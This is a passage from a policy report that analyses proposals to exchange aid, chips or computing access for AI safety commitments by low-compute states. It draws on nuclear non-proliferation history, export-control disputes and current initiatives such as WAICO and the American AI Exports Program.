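| Incident reporting | 6 | $0.6 million | $1.3 million |
| Testing models in local languages | 12 | $1.2 million | $2.7 million |
| Licensing and inspecting data centres | 30 | $2.5 million | $6.1 million |
| All three | 48 | $4.3 million | $10 million |

The $40 million in the invented exchange would therefore pay for the more expensive version of all three offices for about four years. It would cover little of the cost of securing power stations, banks and hospitals, which could easily exceed the cost of everything in the table.

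Data centres cost far more. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports that a single frontier cluster can contain 200,000 chips, draw 300 megawatts and cost more than $7 billion. That money would run the cheaper version of the three offices in 100 countries for about 16 years. Canada's spending shows a similar gap. Vota's *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (2025) puts the country's computing strategy at $2 billion. That is forty times the institute's budget.

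The offices look less cheap when compared with what donors usually give. In 100 countries they would cost about $430 million a year, while new contributions to the ozone fund for 2027–2029 average only $120 million a year. Without inspectors, whom many countries do not yet need, the offices would still cost about $180 million a year. The AI industry could easily afford that, but aid ministries probably could not.

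A state that hosts data centres could recover part of the cost from their operators. By NDTV's figures, a 50-megawatt site costs roughly $1.2 billion to build. A yearly licence fee of 0.1% of that would raise $1.2 million, so the fees from two such sites would almost pay for the inspection office. This would apply the polluter-pays principle on a small scale, and donors could then concentrate on countries with no operators to charge.

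### When the state wants a data centre

Donors could try to limit their spending by paying only the incremental cost of each duty, as the ozone fund does. In the earlier example, they would pay 10 for a duty that costs 10, leaving the state with its safety benefit of 3. If the state can take only one offer, it would do better with the rival's computing time, which is worth 5. A government that wants computing power may have little interest in a fully funded inspectorate. To match the rival's offer, the donors would have to add something worth at least 2, and computing time is the obvious choice.

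They could also question whether the state needs a large data centre at all. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in the release carried by Cameroon Concord News that developing economies do not need "large models or big data centers" and can adapt small, cheap tools instead. Vota is harsher, arguing that national AI programmes deepen the dependence they are meant to end. Both may be right about the economics, but India has committed $1.25 billion to its programme. A government may want its own machines for security or prestige, or because it does not trust foreign suppliers to keep serving it.

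Few poor states can buy those machines themselves. Between 2022 and 2024, developing countries paid $741 billion more on their foreign debts than they received in new financing, according to World Bank figures in The Business Times' *人工智能投资热潮的负面效应* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan, who then headed the UN's trade and development body, said in GZERO Media's *Inclusion by design* that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on debt service than on health or education. For such governments, even $4.3 million a year for the three offices competes with nurses' pay. If donors plan to stop paying the salaries after four years and hand over responsibility for them, they should ask at the start which budget will cover them.

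Donated hardware creates the same problem sooner. A one-megawatt cluster, with about 670 advanced chips, would cost a donor roughly $23 million, by NDTV's figures. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it all year would cost $1.3 million, about twice the budget of the incident-reporting office. If the chips need replacing after five years, the recipient would also have to save nearly $5 million a year. Together, electricity and savings would exceed the cost of the cheaper version of all three safety offices, even without engineers' salaries.

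The country may also lack reliable power. The World Bank finds that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa don't have reliable electricity. A donor could avoid these costs by giving the country's universities time on a computing cluster abroad, but the universities would have no cluster to use once the donor stopped paying.

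## What changes when the transferred technology is dual-use?

When the ozone fund gave a refrigerator factory new equipment, the equipment itself helped protect the ozone layer because it let the factory stop using CFCs. Advanced chips and powerful AI models, by contrast, are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Suppose a government receives 5,000 advanced chips for promising to license its data centres. The country now has a licensing rule, but it also has 5,000 more chips that somebody could misuse, so the transfer can add to the risks the commitment was meant to reduce.

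The four donors in the earlier example together gained 16 from a duty that cost them 7, which left a surplus of 9. If they provided chips instead of cash, they would have to subtract from that surplus the harm they expected the chips to do, a deduction that donors to the ozone fund never had to make. If that harm exceeded 9, the four donors would be better off with no exchange.

Governments have been trading dual-use nuclear technology for restraint since the 1950s, and political scientists still disagree about whether the trade backfired.

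### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of atomic energy through an international agency, an idea that became known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. According to Brown, in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, governments created it to improve security by reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. Its staff both inspect civilian nuclear programmes and help countries use nuclear technology, and these two jobs can conflict.

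*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites an American government report that concluded as early as 1946 that bombs and peaceful nuclear energy need the same industry and technology. A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. A civilian programme also trains scientists and gives a government an innocent explanation for buying suspicious equipment.

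The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this bargain part of international law. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose, with consideration for the needs of developing countries.

This structure differs from the climate convention's, where developing countries' duties may depend on support. Members must exercise their Article IV right in conformity with their promises about weapons, but the promise not to build weapons does not depend on receiving technology, so a member that never receives a reactor must still keep it. Negotiators could hardly have accepted the lack of a reactor as an excuse for building a bomb, which would do far more harm than a country missing its emissions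 target for lack of money. Any AI duty of comparable importance, such as a promise not to help anyone build biological weapons with AI, should be unconditional for the same reason.

### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that peaceful nuclear assistance contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. He assembled a dataset of more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially when they also faced threats to their security.

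Even less sensitive assistance, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a research reactor, was associated with a higher risk of proliferation, and Fuhrmann concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". He includes short case studies of India and Pakistan. India is the best-known example. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, both provided for peaceful use.

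A correlation like Fuhrmann's could arise because help makes weapons cheaper and so tempts governments towards them, or because governments that already want weapons seek help. Critics have also questioned which kinds of help matter. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to the article in the same journal. Kroenig's research links the spread of weapons to a much narrower category he calls sensitive assistance: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology (for extracting plutonium from used fuel) and bomb designs.

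Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements. He points out that more than twenty countries signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so agreements are weak evidence of what happens when a country has a nuclear energy programme. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The number of programmes in the table is calculated from his rates.

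| Situation in a given year | Observations | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. If reactors under construction are included, countries with reactors started programmes at more than twice the rate of those without. Much of that gap seems to reflect the kind of country that builds reactors. Once Miller allows for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds are 40% higher for countries with reactors, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Industrial capacity by itself multiplies the odds by about seven.

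Miller acknowledges that fifteen programmes are very few to build statistics on. If he drops Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, the higher rate is no longer statistically significant, even before he adjusts for anything. His comparison of success rates is just as fragile. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea, a debatable case, in the first group changes these figures to five of ten and two of seven.

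Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Scientific training and research reactors spread knowledge without attracting much attention. A power programme also spreads knowledge, but it is large and needs foreign companies and usually foreign fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Miller argues that these features make a parallel weapons programme easier for intelligence agencies to discover and sanctions more damaging. Israel built its reactor in secret with French help and had no energy programme to attract attention. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely unnoticed, partly because American analysts expected it to start with a power reactor.

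Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that peaceful cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. For example, a physicist with foreign training can take a job abroad, in which case the weapons programme loses her too.

### Help from the inspectors' own agency

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programme, which earlier researchers had left out. The programme is the most widely available form of nuclear assistance and part of what members get for giving up weapons.

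Much of this programme is unrelated to weapons. For instance, the Agency helps hospitals treat cancer with radiation and helps farmers control insects. Brown and Kaplow therefore separated projects by type, and found the link to weapons programmes in aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that produce reactor fuel and deal with it after use. This does not prove that the Agency caused any government to want a bomb, since a government that already wants one has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects. Either way, it would be awkward for the Agency to supply that help while its inspectors look for weapons programmes.

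Brown and Kaplow's finding is more useful for an AI fund than Fuhrmann's, because it suggests a donor can reduce the danger by choosing what to give. A fund could pay for language testing and hospital security with little worry, and review more strictly anything that helps a recipient train large models. Adan and colleagues make technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities two of the three pillars of their framework. A fund that both provides computing power and inspects data centres would also have the Agency's mixed motives, and its staff might hesitate to report a recipient whose flagship project they had approved.

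### Restraints that suppliers had to build

Miller argues that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is weak largely because governments worried about it from the start. In the 1970s the United States opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in each case it stopped at least part of the sale or secured tighter terms. In 1978 it made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities, including those built by other suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporters coordinate their rules, adopted the same condition in 1992. The main suppliers took almost forty years after Eisenhower's speech to agree on these provider-side conditions.

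Competition between suppliers makes such conditions hard to keep. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its cooperation agreement with the United States, and some American officials wanted the same promise from every future partner. In January 2012 the Obama administration told Congress that it would not insist on this, according to Arms Control Today's *Officials Spell Out Nuclear Trade Policy*. World Nuclear News' *USA balances trade and proliferation concerns* reports the administration's reasoning that if American companies lost sales because of strict terms, the United States would lose its influence over foreign nuclear programmes and could set no conditions at all. The argument has merit, but a supplier can use it to justify dropping almost any condition.

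Suppliers may also care less about safety than they say publicly. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009), a second study of the same 2,000 agreements, found that countries gave nuclear help for strategic reasons. It found very little sign that non-proliferation norms explained who received that help. An AI supplier that shares chips to win an ally will be reluctant to take them back if the ally files its incident reports late.

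### Peaceful use against export controls

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons contain promises similar to Article IV, and governments have argued for decades about what they mean. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) gives members a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), members should not maintain restrictions among themselves that would hamper peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention.

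Both treaties also forbid members to help anyone acquire such weapons. Pesticides and nerve gas require some of the same chemicals, and the fermenters in a vaccine plant could also grow anthrax. When an exporter receives an order for fermenters, one article therefore encourages the sale, while another makes the exporter responsible for what the buyer does with them.

Since 1985, a number of mostly Western exporting countries have coordinated their controls on these goods through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement without a treaty. Australia proposed it after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Iran and many non-aligned countries have long called its controls discriminatory, because they gave up chemical weapons and accepted inspections but still face export licences designed by a group they do not belong to. Members answer that they refuse few sales, and that they use licences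 to keep their own promise not to help anyone build weapons.

In 1992, shortly before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, the group's members undertook to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the treaty. More than thirty years later, the group still exists and has extended its control lists. Recipients can reasonably see this as a promise that the suppliers did not keep. Suppliers can reply that they promised only a review, and that Iraq and Syria showed how useful the controls were.

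The dispute also affected inspections. In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system for checking compliance, and several developing countries wanted the system to include limits on export controls. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no compliance system or inspectors. The US reasons included the threat to export controls and the risks to biodefence work and companies' secrets.

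An AI declaration that promised "access to AI technology for peaceful purposes" would invite the same dispute. The drafters could avoid some of it by naming what the suppliers will provide and stating that everything else stays subject to the suppliers' export laws. Low-compute states would probably find that text less attractive, but they would know what they would receive. Suppliers that intend to relax controls for states with a good record should say who will judge the record and by what date.

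### What an AI supplier could transfer

An AI exchange could include seven kinds of transfer. The ratings in this table are judgements and would change with the amount transferred and the recipient.

| Transfer | Potential for misuse | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier monitor its use? | Value to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Low, though it frees other funds | Only future instalments | Yes, through audits | High, because the recipient chooses |
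| Training | Low for inspectors, higher for model developers | No | Hardly | Lasting, if the people stay |
| Safety tools | Mostly low | Only future updates | Hardly | Modest for most governments |
| Remote model access | Medium; the supplier can refuse requests | Yes, at once | Yes, it can see the requests | High for users, little for local developers |
| Remote computing time | Medium to high | Yes, at once | Partly | High for universities and companies |
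| Chips | High, including resale | Not usually | Poorly | High, given power and engineers |
| Open weights | High for capable models | Never | No | High, given chips to run them |

Safety tools are closest to the ozone case because they can reduce the hazard wherever they are used. They include software for testing models, formats for incident reports and systems that defend computer networks. As an example of sharing between rivals, Dennis and colleagues cite the United States, which shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. They also suggest sharing AI for cyber defence, since stopping an attack in one country can keep it from spreading to others. A few safety tools carry risks. A detailed test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon, for instance, could show an attacker which questions to ask. A donor could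 run such tests on the recipient's behalf instead of sharing them.

Money and training are slightly riskier than they appear. A government that receives $10 million for inspectors it would have hired anyway can spend the $10 million it saves on chips. Fuhrmann's finding about nuclear scientists is a reason for caution about training, but a data-centre inspector learns less about building dangerous models than a nuclear physicist learns about building bombs. Courses for engineers who train large models are closer to the nuclear case.

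Remote access gives the supplier the most control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what users ask and refuse dangerous requests. Recipients may dislike that visibility, especially if officials use the model for tax records or police work. Rented computing time is harder to supervise because the customer brings its own software. Dennis and colleagues distinguish services that give customers direct virtual access to the hardware from those that offer ready-made tools for building applications. The first kind is more useful to skilled developers, who can try out new designs on it, but the second gives the supplier a much better idea of what the customer is doing.

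The owner of a chip can use it for any purpose or sell it to someone else. Open-weight models are even harder to control, since users can copy them without limit and retrain them to remove their safeguards. Access to these models also can't be made conditional on safety commitments, because once a developer has published a model, any state can download it, whether or not it has accepted those commitments.

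The risk a transfer adds also depends on what is already available. If a free model can do almost everything that a supplier's private model can, access to the private model adds little danger, but it is also worth little to recipients. The transfers that suppliers are comfortable making will therefore often be too limited to persuade recipients to make safety commitments in return.

### When sharing speeds up a race

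Transferred technology can also be dangerous even if the recipient never misuses it. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argue that sharing technology can intensify a race to develop risky technologies by narrowing the gap between the leader and its competitors.

Suppose one developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend six months testing a new model for dangerous behaviour and still release it first. If a transfer of chips or training methods cuts the lead to three months, the same six months of testing would put the rival in front. The leader now has a reason to test for only two months. The rival, which used to have little chance of winning, has a reason to hurry as well. These incentives arise even if neither developer breaks a promise or uses the technology for anything forbidden.

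This is a strong argument against giving frontier technology to a country close to the frontier. It hardly applies to most low-compute states, because a university with a few hundred chips is unlikely to push anyone to develop AI faster. It could apply to a host such as Malaysia if a foreign developer rents the chips the supplier provided, and to rich states that want their own frontier companies.

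Sharing might also ease the race to develop AI. Dennis and colleagues list this as a possible motive, and suggest that a country with a dominant lead could share some benefits to reassure competitors that their basic economic and security interests are safe. A government that expects to receive the benefits of AI anyway has less reason to gamble on developing it first. The leading country would have to share finished products or income, though, because sharing the means of development would narrow its lead. Dennis and colleagues also propose that such schemes include monitoring to verify that developers are working safely, which would help only if the monitors could inspect the leading companies as well as the recipient's.

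### The price of a switch that someone else controls

Among transfers that provide real AI capability, those that the supplier can most easily revoke leave the recipient most dependent. If a ministry runs its tax office on a foreign model, the office can't operate once the supplier closes the account. A ministry that owns chips and has downloaded a model keeps both even if it breaks its safety commitments.

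The supplier sees revocable access (access it can end after granting it) as a safeguard against misuse and a way to enforce the exchange. The recipient has to consider every other reason the supplier might end access, such as a trade dispute, a change of president or a vote at the United Nations.

The risk that a supplier will not renew access makes the technology worth less to the recipient. Suppose a computing account is worth 5 a year to a state over a four-year agreement, or 20 in total. If the government thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that the supplier will not renew the account, for reasons unrelated to safety, its expected value is 5 in the first year, 4 in the second, 3.2 in the third and 2.56 in the fourth, or 14.76 in total. The supplier would have to add more than 5 to make up the difference, plus enough to cover the cost of rebuilding whatever stopped working when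 the account closed.

The dependence that Miller credits with restraining weapons programmes can also drive a government to acquire the most dangerous part of the technology for itself. In 1974 the United States told Brazil that it could no longer guarantee enriched uranium for the reactors Brazil was planning. The next year Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, together with the technology to enrich its own uranium, which American officials did not want it to have.

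To reassure buyers, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A member in good standing with the agency's inspectors can buy from it if its normal supply breaks down for political reasons. The reserve holds only enough to fuel roughly one large reactor, but its release does not depend on the supplier that caused the problem. Dennis and colleagues describe shared pools of computing power like CERN, the European physics laboratory that several states fund together. If such a pool's rules allowed cut-offs only for safety reasons, it could offer AI buyers similar assurance, though it would still need chips from the same few companies.

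Suppliers could also combine permanent transfers with conditional access. A state might permanently keep its inspectors, safety tools and a modest open-weight model, but have access to stronger models and larger clusters only while it meets its commitments. If the supplier withdrew, the state would lose its best technology, but its hospitals and tax office could keep running on what it already had. Power reactors are a rough precedent, since the buyer owns the reactor and the supplier controls the fuel. The precedent is weaker for AI because a chip can work for years without further supplies from its manufacturer, although it falls further behind the newest chips each year.

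### Could chips report where they are?

Hardware controls would give chip suppliers some of the influence that reactor fuel suppliers have. The most developed idea is a location check, in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip can be. A supplier could then notice that chips it had sold to Malaysia were somewhere else.

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips. In July, the White House recommended exploring such checks in its plan for AI. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December that it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and news reports said the software could show which country a chip was in. Smugglers would not install a voluntary tool, so it would reassure a supplier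 only about honest customers.

Location checks would also miss remote access, since a customer in another country can still use a chip that never leaves Johor. In an exchange with a low-compute state, location checks would be most useful for proving that the state had kept a promise about re-exports. They could replace some of the guesswork in comparing trade records.

Other proposed controls would also restrict how a chip is used. A chip could stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed its licence, or be unable to join a cluster above a certain size. The supplier could revoke use of such a chip as it can revoke a cloud account, leaving the buyer with much of the dependence it had hoped to avoid by buying hardware. An attacker who learned to operate the controls could also shut down a country's data centres. Nvidia itself argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches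 or back doors.

China's reaction suggests how buyers might respond. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials had been reading about the American proposals, and the proposals alone made them suspicious of existing chips.

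## Which AI exchanges have been proposed, and what is on offer now?

Buyers' suspicion of controlled chips is a problem for the most detailed proposals for an AI exchange, because they use access to chips as the reward. A state could buy or borrow advanced chips only if it regulated AI properly. No government appears to have offered low-compute states these terms. Since 2025, governments and development banks have offered these states aid and trade, on conditions that mostly don't concern the safety of AI systems.

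### Three proposals that reward safety with chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a plan modeled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep high-risk technology from states that do not join.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with a certificate could import advanced chips.

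The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, and has drafted an agreement to halt its development. Its Technical Governance Team explains in a post how the draft would attract reluctant countries.

| Proposal | Who gives | Who receives | What members owe | What a defaulting or departing state faces |
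|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | The states that gain most from frontier AI | Other members, especially in the Global South | Safety rules for frontier AI at home, controls on supplies to non-members | Possible expulsion and loss of frontier hardware and software |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | States that export chips | States that import them | A certified set of rules for frontier AI | No imports of advanced chips |
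| Draft agreement to halt superintelligence (MIRI Technical Governance Team) | Wealthier members | Lower-income members | A halt to dangerous development, with monitored chips and research | Escalating action against any move towards superintelligence; a leaver must first help neutralise its clusters |

O'Keefe's plan is the closest to the invented $40 million exchange, because he treats the benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation. Poorer members could choose among cash, training, subsidised access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, and reserved computing capacity to run them. He wants these states to help write the terms from the start, partly because China may offer them technology with fewer conditions.

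He also worries that a recipient could collect chips and model weights and then leave. His list of benefits includes access to models instead of their weights, which reduces this danger.

Expulsion would be a much weaker threat against the United States, which would still have its chips if it stopped contributing. O'Keefe acknowledges that arms control bodies have persistently lacked money and that states may not fund this one any better.

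Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers less. A certified state may import chips but still has to pay for them, so the offer is valuable to Saudi Arabia and nearly worthless to a government that can't afford a cluster. Belfield also wants the agency he proposes to promote research, access and benefit-sharing, and poor states would depend on that part of its work.

The rules he has in mind would develop in four phases. Developers would first assess the risks of a large training run before starting it, then meet stricter security standards. Data centres would later report their usage and admit auditors, and regulators would eventually decide whether a developer could release a high-risk model.

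Such rules suit countries where companies train frontier models. In most low-compute states, they would apply to nobody, like the hypothetical Bolivian licence, but could still be expensive. By the earlier estimates, an office that licenses and inspects data centres costs at least $2.5 million a year, or $12.5 million over five years, while a cluster of 670 advanced chips costs about $23 million. If the agency required a full inspectorate, the certificate would add more than half to the cost for a country that wanted only that one cluster. The agency could avoid this by offering small importers a certificate with fewer requirements, similar to the nuclear inspectors' Small Quantities Protocol.

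Belfield thinks chips give suppliers more leverage than nuclear goods do. Six to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in the AI supply chain. But he assumes that better models will continue to need much more compute. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to train such models with far fewer chips or to spread the training over many sites.

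MIRI's draft would require the most of its members. They would have to gather their advanced chips into registered clusters, let others verify how the chips are used, and forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host or assist banned research anywhere in the world. In return, poorer members would get technical assistance, help with their costs, and time on the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial work.

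MIRI's team has two reasons for wanting small countries to join. Monitoring costs a small economy proportionally more, so a small country may stay out unless somebody helps to pay. Members could also secretly move research to an unmonitored country, even one without advanced chips, since researchers can work there on better training methods.

The penalties probably do more than the inducements to make joining attractive. Non-members would lose access to chips and could face import bans on their AI services. Any state, member or not, that moved credibly towards superintelligence would risk sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. As in the earlier formula, such threats lower the payment a state would accept.

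Under MIRI's draft, a member that left would have twelve months to help neutralise its computing clusters. Malaysia could lose an industry this way, while Bolivia would have almost nothing to give up. A non-binding declaration could offer the same incentives, but its members could leave at any time and keep their data centres.

### Other meanings of "conditional"

*International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" whose duties begin when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would then examine the model and the developer's security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if they found the risks unacceptable. Because the trigger is compute, a state would owe the same oversight however much support it received.

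The threshold determines whether low-compute states would have anything to oversee. In the proposals the paper reviews, thresholds range from 10²¹ calculations (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would reach the lower figure in about a month, so almost any university with a modern chip could trigger the treaty. Reaching the higher figure in three months would take roughly 3,200 H100s, which few low-compute states have in one place.

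The same paper warns donors that tests of AI models are still too immature to certify that a model is safe, because nobody can foresee every way it might cause harm. A donor could therefore pay a regulator for carrying out and publishing agreed tests, but shouldn't make the payment depend on proof that a model is harmless.

The Oxford benefit-sharing framework uses "conditions" more ambiguously. Adan and colleagues define AI benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". This could mean that recipients must handle what they receive safely, for example by protecting a model from theft, or that they must address AI risk more generally, for example by reporting incidents in their hospitals. Only the second would be an exchange of benefits for safety duties, since the first is a safeguard on the transfer itself that a careful donor would want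 even if it asked for nothing in return.

The framework also sets out what "Global Majority" states, meaning most countries outside the rich West, would need to have in place before they could benefit. This readiness is a different kind of requirement because it depends on what a country is able to use. To be ready for a computing cluster, for example, a country needs reliable electricity but may not need AI laws.

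### Aid with no safety duty attached

In an exchange for safety, a recipient that stopped reporting serious AI incidents would lose some of the support. This is one way to tell such an exchange from other support.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he gave a target of $3 billion. He presented the fund as help that poorer countries need and did not ask them to take on safety duties in return, so a recipient that filed no incident reports would keep its support unless the fund's eventual rules said otherwise.

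The UN has also dealt with money and governance separately. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists one General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity and another that set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A government can take part in the dialogue without receiving money, or receive training without promising anything there. Linking the two would need a new decision, and many developing countries might see this as a new condition on help they had already been offered.

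Three billion dollars would be a large sum for safety work, enough to fund the cheaper version of the incident-reporting, language-testing and inspection offices in 100 countries for about seven years. But computing power could easily use up all of it. The figure is also a target for voluntary contributions, not the amount pledged.

The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme set a larger target in February 2026, when they launched an initiative in Nairobi to mobilise up to $10 billion for AI in Africa by 2035. "Mobilise" usually covers private investment and loans as well as grants, as South Africa found with its coal partnership, so African governments can't count on $10 billion in aid. The initiative aims to promote growth and jobs. Development banks do attach conditions to their loans, but these normally concern repayment, procurement, and social or environmental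 harm. A bank could treat an untested AI system in a hospital as such a harm and refuse to finance it. That would make one project safer without asking the government for a wider safety commitment.

The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which finances foreign purchases of Emirati goods and services, is to carry it out with the country's aid agency. If Zambia wanted software to help its clinics read X-rays, for example, the office could lend it the money to buy the software from an Emirati company, and Zambia would repay the loan over several years. The loan would be conditional on buying from an Emirati company, not on AI safety, so if Zambia stopped reporting AI incidents, it would keep the software and still owe the same debt.

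The Emirates is an unusual donor because it depends on another supplier itself. Emirati companies run their largest AI systems on American chips, which they buy on American terms. An African ministry that used those systems could lose access to them because of a dispute between Abu Dhabi and Washington.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is making its offer through a new international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

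After signing the agreement, countries still have to ratify or accept it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, and the spokesman said that China was the first member to do so. Russia's government has also accepted it, by a decree effective 26 November, according to the Russian news site Klerk.ru. The organisation had not yet settled its leadership when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* described it, so most of its benefits are still only planned.

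SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Most have limited technology of their own. The list includes South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil, but not the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

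WAICO plans to train people, support joint research, and match countries that need AI with members that can supply it. For example, a ministry of agriculture might ask for a tool that recognises crop diseases, and a Chinese institute might offer one. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards and support open-source AI.

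WAICO's stated aims include safety. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) refers to developing AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". But neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions any safety duty for members, or any support that a member would lose by neglecting one. On these accounts, WAICO offers cooperation and aid, and a member that did not report incidents could still attend its courses.

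WAICO's founding document is a treaty, yet on these accounts it requires much less of its members than the invented joint statement requires of one low-compute state. The work on standards could eventually produce safety duties. If the council adopted a common form for incident reports and reserved its training for members that used it, WAICO would be offering training in exchange for a modest safety measure. Standards can also create dependence without any written condition. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. A country whose hospitals and tax offices all use Chinese systems may find it expensive to choose other rules later, regardless of what it signed.

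### What the United States asks for its chips

American chips come with many more conditions. In its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which set general terms for almost every country. The rule covered advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights, and sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under American arms embargoes faced the strictest ones.

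Most low-compute states were in the large group between them. The rule would have capped their chip imports, but a government could have raised its cap by agreeing with Washington on export controls and technology security. This was a worldwide provider-side condition, though it concerned security more than the testing of AI systems. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the terms.

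President Trump replaced the general ceilings with export promotion and individual deals. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims are to spread American technology, standards and governance models, and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

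Each package must include measures to secure its models and systems. This requirement is the part of the programme closest to safety, but it falls on the American sellers. The order does not require the buyer's government to license data centres, test models or report incidents, so a low-compute state could buy an entire package without having an AI regulator.

The Gulf states have negotiated their own terms. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent American technology from being diverted. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

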